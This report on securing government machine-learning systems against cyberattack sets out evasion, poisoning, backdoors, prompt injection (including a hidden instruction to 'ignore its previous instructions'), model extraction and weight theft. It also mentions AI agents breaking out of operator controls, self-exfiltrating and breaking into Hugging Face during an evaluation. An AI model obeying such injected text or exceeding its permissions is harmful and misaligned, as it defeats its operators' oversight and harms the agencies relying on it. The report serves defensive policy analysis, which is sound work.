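# Protecting government and defence machine-learning systems from cyberattack: what national cybersecurity policy requires and where it falls short

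## How machine-learning systems are attacked and how cyber policy reaches them

Machine learning is a way of making software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm processes a large body of data and adjusts a long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples well enough. The trained model can then be used on new material, for example to label an image, flag an email or draft a paragraph. Anyone who copies the weights has, for practical purposes, copied the model.

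Government agencies and defence contractors run machine-learning systems alongside their ordinary computers, and the rules that protect both come mainly from general cybersecurity policy. The highest-level document in that policy is the national cybersecurity strategy, in which a government sets out the cyber threats it faces, its aims and its priorities. A strategy usually binds no one until an order, a law or a contract puts it into effect. How well it protects a machine-learning system therefore depends on how people attack these systems and on how the strategy becomes a requirement for contractors.

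The usual vocabulary for the attacks comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's standards agency. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's latest finished taxonomy, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of attack, and the attacker's aim, access and knowledge. It divides systems into predictive models, which sort or score things, and generative models, which produce text, images or other content. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, open for comment until 18 December, that concentrates on agents, meaning models that take actions through software tools. The new *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 edition used "AI". Other recent US documents do the same, and the change is mainly one of terminology.

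### An invented example: the triage system

The triage system is an invented example. A government agency gets 10,000 reports a day. A language model (a generative model that works on text) reads each one and marks 2% of them, or 200 a day, as urgent. Officials handle those before the other 9,800. The agency's contractor took an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) on 50,000 of the agency's records. The contractor also hosts the system on its own servers. Outsiders can write text that ends up in the reports, and some of them may care a lot about how the system handles it.

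An attacker can target such a system through its training data, which includes the 50,000 records and whatever the original developer gathered from the internet. Other targets are the weights, the code and file formats that store and run them, and the query interface, through which users submit text and receive answers. Many systems also have connected tools, such as a mailbox or a database that the model can operate. The triage system would have such a tool if the agency let it send alerts by itself.

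### The main attacks

Evasion means altering an input so that a working model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. An outsider who wants the triage system to overlook a report might reword it, pad it and misspell the telling words until the model ranks it as routine. Much of the early research concerned images, where a change too small for a person to notice can flip the label, and often assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Such knowledge helps, but Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers who can only query the model also succeed, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries.

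Attacks outside the laboratory have used cruder methods. ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to check people claiming unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. In another case that Vassilev and colleagues describe, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without computing an optimal disturbance. Such methods may not belong in the same category as gradient optimisation, but they matter to an agency deciding what to defend against because people have tried them tens of thousands of times.

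In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Some attackers want to ruin the model, some want wrong answers on a few chosen cases, and others want to install a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker picked, such as a particular phrase. Suppose the agency reuses old reports as training material. Without access to the agency's computers, an outsider could send in harmless reports for months, each with the same odd reference code. Officials would correctly label them routine. After the next round of fine-tuning, the code alone may be enough to push a report of a real emergency down among the 9,800.

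Poisoning is harder in practice than this suggests, because the attacker needs some control over the training data. The documented cases that Vassilev and colleagues collect all involve systems that kept learning from whatever data they received. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to corrupt its spam filter. Others submitted many near-identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that pools malware samples, so that it would misclassify that family. An agency can prevent most such attacks by retraining rarely and screening its records. It can do much less to prevent poisoning of the base model, because developers gather training text from all over the web, often from published lists of addresses, and an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on such a list and change its contents.

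The triage system is most plainly vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model obeys the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a closely similar example in which a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate adds hidden text telling it to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV. An attacker could hide a similar line in a report to the agency by using white type on a white page. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party writes the text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types in the instructions.

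In SQL injection, the older attack in the post's title, an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Developers learned to prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the database its instructions and data separately so that it can never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the agency's instructions followed by the outsider's report as one stretch of text, and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and proposes treating the model as "inherently confusable" and limiting what a confused model can do. On that view, the harm depends on the tools connected to the model. A triage system that can only attach labels might attach a wrong one, but if it also has access to a mailbox, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with that mailbox.

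Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by querying it and training another model on its answers. People call it distillation when the copy is trained on a stronger model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues use "model extraction" more broadly, for learning anything about a model's structure or weights through queries, and they cite a result that queries cannot produce an exact copy. Attackers seldom need an exact copy, however. Someone with an account on the triage system could submit a few thousand made-up reports, note which ones it marks urgent, and train a substitute that mostly agrees with the original. The attacker could then test evasive wordings on the substitute without those tests appearing in the contractor's logs.

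In weight theft, an intruder on the contractor's servers, or an employee, copies the model's weights file itself. The base model in this case is public, but the contractor changed its weights by training on 50,000 agency records, and language models memorise some of what they train on. Whoever holds the file can try to extract those records at leisure, and can also design evasion attacks with full knowledge of the model. The NIST taxonomy does not cover such break-ins, because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the hosting platform to ordinary cybersecurity.

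The last attack, the malicious model file, also looks familiar to a conventional security officer. Developers move models between machines by saving them to files, which is called serialization. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can hold commands that run as soon as someone loads the file. If the contractor downloads its open-weight model from a convincing imitation of the developer's page, the attacker may gain access to the contractor's server before the model has sorted any reports. Scanning files before loading them helps, as does using formats that store only numbers, but neither measure detects a backdoor in the numbers themselves.

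### Why there may be nothing to patch

An ordinary software flaw is at a specific place in the code. If a program fails to check the length of an input, for example, someone finds the faulty line, the vendor rewrites it and issues a patch, agencies install the patch, and an auditor can confirm the version number. Much of cybersecurity administration assumes this sequence.

Evasion, backdoors and prompt injection exploit behaviour that a model learned, which developers cannot fix by rewriting a line of code. The behaviour is spread across the model's weights, which may number in the billions and cannot be read like a program. Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations may be unable to audit weights in the way they can often audit open-source software. Retraining is the closest equivalent to a patch, but its results are uncertain. Developers can train a model on correctly labelled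 adversarial examples, which makes it more robust but usually less accurate on normal inputs. Backdoors in a base model can also survive later fine-tuning, so the contractor should not count on fine-tuning with its 50,000 records to remove one.

An attack may also go unnoticed. Suppose the triage system labels 10,000 reports a day, 200 of them urgent, and a backdoor makes it mark one of the urgent reports as non-urgent. Overall accuracy drops by a hundredth of a percentage point. The system misses an extra 0.5% of urgent reports, which officials would struggle to tell from its normal error. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this in any case, because a system that marked nothing urgent would still be right 98% of the time. Indiscriminate poisoning, which degrades every answer, tends to show up in such measures, so a careful attacker avoids it.

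The common machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those that cryptographers can give for certain schemes under stated conditions, and most defences are trusted because they seem to work. Vassilev and colleagues describe a result showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, built on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports securing AI by continuous monitoring and updating. This is hard to reconcile with any scheme that inspects a system and then certifies it for some years.

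General cybersecurity still helps protect machine-learning systems. Access limits and encryption protect a file of model weights as they do any other valuable file. Engineers can also limit the harm from a weakness the model has learned, without removing it, by designing the rest of the system as though the model's output might come from an attacker. But general cybersecurity rules tend to lack a way to check whether the model itself behaves properly when someone is trying to make it misbehave.

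### Three matters under one heading

Policy texts often use "AI and cybersecurity" for three different things. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a December 2025 guide to applying its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, separates them into "secure", "defend" and "thwart". "Secure" means protecting machine-learning systems from attack, "defend" means using AI for cybersecurity, and "thwart" means resisting attackers who use AI.

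Attacks carried out with AI get the most attention. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by Congress's audit office, describes one from February 2026 in which a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to break into devices at scale. The devices had weak passwords and no second login step, and the attacker had passwords stolen in earlier incidents. In June 2026 another attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. Neither attacker targeted a machine-learning model. Stronger passwords would have helped in the first case, but they would not protect the triage system from hidden text in a report.

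Defence with AI covers tools that examine network traffic or search source code for flaws. The categories overlap here because a defensive model can itself be attacked. Researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a substitute model and using what they learned from it against the real one. An agency that buys such a tool improves its defences but must also protect the tool itself.

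It is easy to confuse protecting AI with using it for defence. In a single paragraph of the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), the administration promises to "secure the AI technology stack", adopt AI-enabled tools against intruders, and use AI agents for network defence. Only the first promise is about attacks on AI, so a reader who counts mentions of the term without checking the target in each sentence will overestimate how much attention that subject gets.

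*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, gives voluntary advice on agents that break through their operators' controls when no operator or adversary has told them to. Such an incident resembles an attack on AI, and would count as one if an outsider had steered the agent with hidden text.

### From strategy to audit

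The White House presents the strategy as a statement of priorities that will guide action through "follow-on policy vehicles". Only those later policies contain binding requirements. EDUCAUSE is a technology association, and many of its members are universities and colleges. Its *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* tells them that neither the strategy nor the accompanying executive order gives members any new regulatory obligation.

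The next link is either an executive order, which the president uses to direct agencies, or a law passed by Congress. The links need not come in order, because a law can take effect without a strategy. Congress passed the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) three months before the strategy appeared. This section of the annual defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to write a security policy for its AI. The main statute for federal systems in general is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026).

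A law of this kind usually leaves technical measures to a standard. The standard divides security into controls, which are individual measures that an organisation must apply and that someone can check, such as limiting who can read a file. FISMA obliges federal agencies to follow certain NIST standards, including the general catalogue of controls. But Vassilev and colleagues state that their taxonomy of attacks is voluntary and creates no legal requirement, so it does not oblige an agency to defend against the attacks it describes, such as prompt injection.

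Standards that bind an agency do not automatically bind its contractors. To hold a contractor to them, the agency needs a contract clause that commits the contractor to applying named controls, and then an audit in which an assessor asks for evidence that it has applied them.

Six US bodies hold most of the responsibility along this route.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| National Cyber Director | Advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates the national strategy across the government |
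| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Oversees agencies' information security from the White House and issues memoranda they must follow, including on buying and using AI |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps civilian agencies defend their networks, can order them to fix particular weaknesses, and advises operators of infrastructure |
| NIST | Writes standards, control catalogues and guidance, but does not enforce them |
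| National Security Agency (NSA) | Sets security requirements for military and intelligence systems and publishes advice for defence contractors |
| Pentagon's chief information officer | Sets the department's cybersecurity policy and runs the scheme for checking contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) |

Being on the list does not guarantee the means to act. The National Cyber Director promised an action plan to accompany the strategy, but the Congressional Research Service found none when the strategy came out in March 2026. In April, EDUCAUSE observed that the administration had not explained in detail how CISA would meet its responsibilities with its current limited capacity.

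Cyber policy reaches the triage system through several layers. The strategy promises to secure the "data, infrastructure, and models" behind US leadership in AI, but it is unclear whether that includes a triage tool at one agency. FISMA is firmer, since it makes the agency answerable for systems that a contractor runs on its behalf. The agency picks controls on access, logging and software updates from NIST's catalogue, and its contracting officer writes them into the hosting agreement. An assessor then asks the contractor who can open the file of model weights. The assessor has no reason to ask whether the model will follow an instruction hidden in white text in a report, unless the standard or the contract requires a test for it.

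## Identifying and ranking the threat actors

An agency has to work out who is likely to attack it before it chooses any protection. For example, it will pay for a test against hidden text only if it expects someone to hide text. US policy documents have usually identified likely attackers by naming countries.

### The attackers in US strategies

The first Trump administration named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea in its 2018 national cyber strategy, and also mentioned terrorists and criminals. The Biden administration named the same four governments in 2023. It ranked China first, as the broadest and most persistent threat, and treated ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, as a danger to national security.

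The White House's strategy of March 2026 does not list threat actors by name. It refers to "adversaries" and cybercriminals, and in one place to "military, intelligence, and criminal adversaries". The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objects that the strategy does not mention China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and that it discusses only cybercrime with any specificity. The strategy does mention Iran once, but only as a country whose nuclear sites the United States attacked, so the objection stands. A government may have diplomatic reasons for leaving names out, but an agency cannot learn from this document which attacker to prepare for first.

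In September 2026 the FBI published a cyber strategy meant to carry out the March document where the bureau has authority. It describes two threats, state-sponsored groups that break into networks to collect intelligence or prepare disruption, and a criminal marketplace that runs ransomware, fraud and cryptocurrency theft as an industry. The FBI names no state in that passage either. Brett Leatherman, who heads its cyber division, was more direct in person and called Beijing the biggest threat, according to The National (2026). MeriTalk reports that his teams are also writing separate strategies on Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. These will be classified, according to The Record, so most contractors will presumably never read them.

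The annual threat assessment of March 2026 is more useful for an unclassified ranking. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to government, private and infrastructure networks, and Russia a persistent and advanced one. It describes Iran's hackers as effective against poorly defended targets and North Korea's as sophisticated, agile and largely after money. It also lists ransomware groups. The assessment's cyber chapter covers threats to networks and critical infrastructure, while its AI chapter is mostly about competition with China and keeping humans in control of machines.

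### What a list of countries leaves out

Knowing which country is behind an attack helps defenders of a network, who can look up how that country's hackers broke in last time, but it helps much less in defending a machine-learning model. The easiest way to attack the triage system is to put a line of white text in a report, and a person in a dispute with a neighbour can write that line about as well as an intelligence officer can.

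A list of countries also omits what each attacker wants. Each aim requires different access, so an agency that has worked out the aim knows roughly where to look for an attack. Someone who wants to copy a model will go after the weights file or the query interface, while someone who wants to corrupt it has to reach the training data or the base model. Misleading a working model requires only a way to feed it text. An attacker who wants to disable the system may not need to touch the model, because encrypting the contractor's servers is enough. A ransomware gang may be very good at disabling systems and have no interest in the other aims.

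### Ranking by capability

The best-known method for ranking attackers of AI systems is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC).

| Tier | Comparable to | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
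| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists ahead of the public state of the art, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

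The tiers classify operations, so a country does not have one fixed tier. An intelligence service that can mount an OC5 operation will do so for a handful of targets and spend far less on the rest.

RAND derived five security levels from the tiers. Its researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and asked experts to rate how feasible each was for each tier, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against a victim with the defences of an average technology company. A countermeasure is first included at the lowest security level whose matching tier scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three lower tiers and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company has to address them only if it aims for Security Level 4 or 5.

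Each score describes a single operation, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though they spread these over many targets.

The experts agreed fairly well about the lower tiers and much less about OC4 and OC5. Most also thought the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. The scores are therefore least reliable for the strongest attackers and for AI-specific attacks, which conventional security specialists know least about.

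RAND's scope is a more serious limit for government systems. RAND considered only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time. It left out data poisoning, and also prompt injection unless it leads to code execution. It saw no value in protecting particular copies of an already public model, and it assumed that weight files are terabytes in size and therefore hard to move unnoticed. The triage system does not fit this scope well. Its base model is public, the sensitive part is what the model retains of 50,000 agency records, and the whole file may be small enough for a memory stick. An agency can use the tiers, but a high RAND security level would not show that the system sorts reports correctly under attack.

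RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five tiers unchanged and applies them to a second asset, the techniques and know-how behind a model. It renames the old security levels weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and adds insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Its experts rated several attacks as feasible even for OC1, the lowest tier, including leaks by former employees and attacks that use exposed passwords or misconfigured systems. These succeed because of the defender's mistakes, so an organisation that prepares only for the most capable attackers may well lose its secrets to much weaker ones.

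Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which turns RAND's highest security level into checkable requirements for AI developers who want that protection by 2028 or 2029. The draft is an overlay on NIST's general catalogue of controls. It aims to keep the model correct and available as well as secret, and the assets it covers include inputs that an attacker could poison and outputs that a rival could distil. The group admits that reliably detecting poisoned or adversarial material remains an open research problem.

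It is unclear whether tiers defined by headcount still make sense, because RAND's feasibility scores describe 2024 and AI tools have since taken over some of the labour that the tiers count in people and months. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 study, expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. The low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to break into devices at scale in February 2026 looks like an early case. Jason Bilnoski, a senior FBI cyber official, partly disagrees. *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026) reports him saying that AI is making attackers faster, but that the basic measures that would have stopped past attacks will also stop those of the next 18 months. Both may be right about networks, but Bilnoski's basic measures do not cover hidden text. For the triage system, it therefore seems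 prudent to assume that an OC1 attacker with a good AI assistant can do what took an OC2 attacker in 2024.

### What attackers have actually done

Distillation is the threat with the most public evidence. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA released an advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation campaigns by China-based companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had used millions of requests since at least late 2024 to extract billions of tokens (fragments of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (Caixin Global, 2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also described which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

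The US developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had made similar accusations in February, according to Just Security. Anthropic alone counted more than 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest user could also reach, so a limit on each account would have caught little of this activity.

The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They also judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed the companies. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation but does not instruct companies to distil American models. Their report, published by AsiaOne as *China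 taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), also shows that some of this work is done openly. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and using them to build 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model further.

The Chinese replies on record are to earlier accusations. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, according to AsiaOne, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. According to TechRadar, the Chinese embassy in Washington had earlier denied similar charges and said Beijing attaches great importance to intellectual property.

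The Chinese officials have a point about distillation as a technique. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, makes the same distinction in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), calling legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but objecting to covert, large-scale copying. The dispute is therefore about scale, fake accounts and breaches of the developers' terms.

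Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power, which favours the second view. The official also speaks for a party to the dispute, and no public measurement accompanies the claim. A security officer does not need to settle this. The advisory is good evidence that companies will query a valuable model on a huge scale to copy it, but it tells us little about what they would do to a government tool that sorts reports.

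The public record of weight theft is much thinner. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. These were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks appear to have started from copies the developers had shared deliberately, and neither involved a break-in by a foreign intelligence service. The poisoning attacks on Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal show that outsiders use this method, but they are not evidence that states do.

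Ranking a foreign intelligence service as highly likely to steal a model's weights or poison the model therefore relies mainly on its record against other targets. This is a reasonable inference, further supported by RAND's interviews with national security experts, many of whom said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. But such secrecy would also hide a threat that is smaller than people fear, so the agency should mark the score as an estimate.

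### Insiders and agents without orders

Strategies seldom list employees of developers or contractors as threat actors. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant danger, and RAND places them in OC3, alongside criminal groups. An insider has far less money and expertise than a criminal group but starts with access to the building, the accounts and perhaps the model weights. RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment.

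In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking trade secrets about AI and passing them to two companies in China (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Trade secrets need not include model weights, but a person with that sort of access may be able to reach both. North Korea places IT workers with false credentials at unwitting companies, and the U.S. Intelligence Community warns that its growing use of such insiders endangers even targets with strong technical defences. A small contractor that hires remote engineers to maintain a government model is an obvious target. Insiders can also leak secrets without hostile intent. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried a great deal about employees who do so in conversation or at conferences.

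"Insider" therefore describes a position that several kinds of attacker can occupy. RAND's tier is about right for a resentful engineer acting alone, but too low for one recruited by a foreign intelligence service, because the service adds its own planning and money to the engineer's access.

An AI agent acting without orders fits the usual categories even less well. Thiergart and colleagues count models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of a developer's network as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, and their draft does not yet include measures specific to such models. In March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, told senators that humans must stay in control of machines that might "autonomously violate" Americans' interests (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as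 Delivered to SSCI*). An incident of this kind occurred four months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation.

An AI agent's ranking depends on the permissions its operator has given it, the tools it can use, and whether its task could be easier to finish by going around a restriction. Budgets and staff numbers are little help. The operator sets the permissions and tools, so an agent is the only actor on the list whose strength the defender largely decides. When an agent obeys hidden text in a document, the attacker is the person who wrote the text, and the agency should score that person instead.

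### Four actors against the triage system

Suppose the agency ranks four actors. The first is a person with a stake in one report, such as a business owner who wants a complaint about the business to be ignored. The others are a foreign intelligence service, an engineer at the contractor, and a coding agent that maintains the contractor's training scripts and might exceed its instructions.

The agency scores each actor from 1 to 5 on capability, motive and access. Capability is how well the actor could carry out the easiest attack that would achieve the aim. Motive is how much the actor would gain or, for the agent, how likely its task is to lead it to attempt the attack. Access is how close the actor is to the asset before the attack begins. The agency multiplies the three scores, for a maximum of 125, because an actor who lacks any one of the three is a small threat.

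| Actor | Urgent-report decision (capability × motive × access) | Model weights (capability × motive × access) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a stake in a report | 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Foreign intelligence service | 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 | 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 |
| Engineer at the contractor | 5 × 1 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 |
| Coding agent without orders | 4 × 1 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 |

For the urgent-report decision, the person with a stake in the result ranks first. Their capability score is 3 because hidden or reworded text is easy to try but does not always work. Motive and access both get the maximum score, because the person cares very much about the result and the system reads whatever outsiders send. The intelligence service can also send reports and would write better attacks, but it gains little from changing the order in which officials read them. The engineer could alter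 the labels directly but has hardly any reason to.

If the asset is the model's weights, the person with a stake drops from first to last in the ranking. The engineer can copy the file with one command and might want it for a future employer. The service has a stronger motive, because the model may have memorised agency records, but it has to break in first. The six companies in the September advisory are the best-documented attackers in the field, but they would score low in both columns because they want general abilities and this model only sorts reports.

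The scores are judgements, so the agency should test how changing them affects the ranking. If many of the reports concern foreign espionage, the service's motive for the first asset might be 4 instead of 2, which would double its total to 100 and put it first. For the weights, lowering the engineer's motive from 2 to 1 reduces the engineer's total to 25, and the service then ranks first. If the service recruits the engineer, the pair combines the engineer's capability (5) and access (5) with the service's motive (4), for a total of 100. That is twice the highest score in the column, and the agency would miss it if it only scored each actor separately.

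The products only rank the actors, so a score of 50 does not mean an actor is twice as likely to attack as one with 25. They also leave out how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. At 10,000 reports a day, one attempt per 10,000 reports averages one attack a day, and most of these are minor. A theft of the model's weights may happen once or never, but nobody can recover the stolen copy. The agency therefore needs to assess harm separately before it spends money.

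### Signs of a bad ranking

A single ranking of threat actors for the whole system is the easiest mistake to spot. If the intelligence service comes first for the weights, the training data and the urgent-report decision, whoever made the ranking probably ordered countries by reputation without considering what each would do with the asset. A ranking that contains only outsiders is also suspect, because many attacks in RAND's list depend on an insider.

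News coverage also distorts rankings. After the September advisory, an agency might put Chinese AI companies at the top for every model it runs, including models no developer would bother to distil. Reports of criminals using AI tools can likewise push criminals too high, although most of those attacks target ordinary networks and belong in the general cyber ranking. Another common error is to treat every state attack as an OC5 operation. A contractor cannot afford to defend against 1,000 specialists with a billion dollars, so it may conclude that nothing would help and neglect measures that stop the far more frequent attacks from lower tiers.

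An agency should record a date and a reason for each threat actor's score, and note whether the reason is a documented case or an inference. Auditors can then check and dispute the score, and the agency can revise it when a new tool or incident changes the threat. A rule about which assets matter most does not rank the actors who threaten them. The US defence authorisation law for 2026, for instance, puts the most capable AI systems first, but a contractor would still have to decide whether its engineers or a foreign intelligence service posed the greater danger to those systems. The agency has not yet used its ranking if reversing the order of the actors would leave every protection unchanged.

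## Judging what United States strategy commits to

An agency that has ranked its attackers will want to know what the national government has promised to do about them. US policy documents make many promises about AI, but these are easy to overrate because they tend to use the same few verbs, such as "secure", "adopt" and "promote", whether or not anybody has to act. A reader can judge them better by asking, for each sentence, what role AI plays in it and who has to carry it out.

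### How to read a commitment

The first step is to sort the strategy's sentences about AI by whether they concern attacks with AI, defence with AI or attacks on AI. Some sentences are about trade or diplomacy and need a separate count, because forcing them into one of the three groups would inflate that group's total.

The reader then checks whether the sentence names a responsible body, a deadline, money and a measure of success. "We" does not count as a responsible body, since in a national strategy it could mean any of dozens of agencies, and "swiftly" does not count as a deadline. A measure of success is a result that an outsider could show the government failed to achieve.

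This invented sentence would pass all four checks: "By 30 September 2027, OMB will spend $20 million on testing civilian agencies' language models, and fewer than 5% of them will obey hidden instructions." A strategy does not have to be this specific, because a later order can add a date or a budget. The most serious gap is the failure to name a responsible body. Without one, nobody has to ask for the money or set the date, and Congress has no official to question about the promise.

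### The March 2026 strategy, sentence by sentence

Seven sentences in the White House strategy mention AI. The table sorts them by the role AI plays.

| Role of AI | Sentences | What they promise | Sentences that name a body, deadline, sum or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| Tool | 3 | AI-powered products to defend federal networks (third pillar); AI tools to detect, divert and deceive intruders; AI agents for network defence and disruption (both fifth pillar) | 0 |
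| Target | 2 | Security for the "AI technology stack", including data centres; security for the data, infrastructure and models behind US leadership in AI (both fifth pillar) | 0 |
| None of these | 2 | Outcompeting sellers of cheap AI with built-in censorship (introduction); diplomacy so that AI advances innovation and stability (fifth pillar) | 0 |

Some of these choices are debatable. The second "target" sentence also contains a promise to frustrate the spread of foreign AI platforms that "censor, surveil, and mislead their users", and a reader could count that half as AI used as a weapon. But it concerns what a chatbot does to its users and has little to do with breaking into computers. Counting it differently would not change the last column.

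The two promises to protect AI are broad. The first covers the "technology stack", which runs from chips and buildings to the finished model, so the government could claim progress by improving physical security at data centres. The second mentions models and data, but only those that underpin US leadership. Neither mentions poisoned training data, hidden instructions or any other way of attacking a model.

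The strategy may not protect an agency's own machine-learning systems because of where its promises appear. The third pillar covers federal networks, but it treats AI only as a tool for defending them. The fifth pillar treats AI as a target of attack, but its subject is national superiority in technology, so its promises may not cover a model like the triage system, which runs on behalf of a federal agency.

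Commitments that do not mention AI can still help protect it. The third pillar also promises constant searches for intruders and zero-trust architecture, in which a network checks each request for access instead of trusting whoever is already inside. Both would make it harder to steal the triage system's weights if they extended to the contractor's servers, but they would not stop the model from following instructions written in white text in a report. The strategy does not assign these commitments to anyone or set dates for them either.

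### Earlier strategies and the AI Action Plan

Earlier strategies gave readers more to check. The 2026 document has 7 pages, compared with 39 in the Biden administration's 2023 strategy and 40 in the 2018 strategy from Trump's first term, according to *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026). Both older strategies set out detailed objectives under each pillar.

The 2023 strategy aimed to make software manufacturers liable for insecure products and to regulate critical infrastructure, whereas the 2026 strategy favours offensive operations and lighter regulation. The Congressional Research Service, however, finds that each of the 2026 strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. Both can be true, since two governments may agree that federal networks need modernising but disagree about whom to compel to act. The change on liability may matter most for machine-learning systems, because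 a rule holding manufacturers liable for insecure software could in principle have covered model developers. In the 2026 strategy, the administration says only that it will "address liability" while reducing the burden of compliance.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addressed attacks on AI more directly by proposing a new centre where companies and government would share information about AI security. More than six months later, the centre was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, knew of no completion date. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he explained that agencies were circulating a draft memo with several options, and that officials wanted to get the design right so that industry would not later set up a parallel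 group. That is a reasonable explanation, but without a date outsiders cannot tell whether the delay reflects careful design or a lack of progress.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order fills only three pages of the Federal Register but is far more specific than the strategy.

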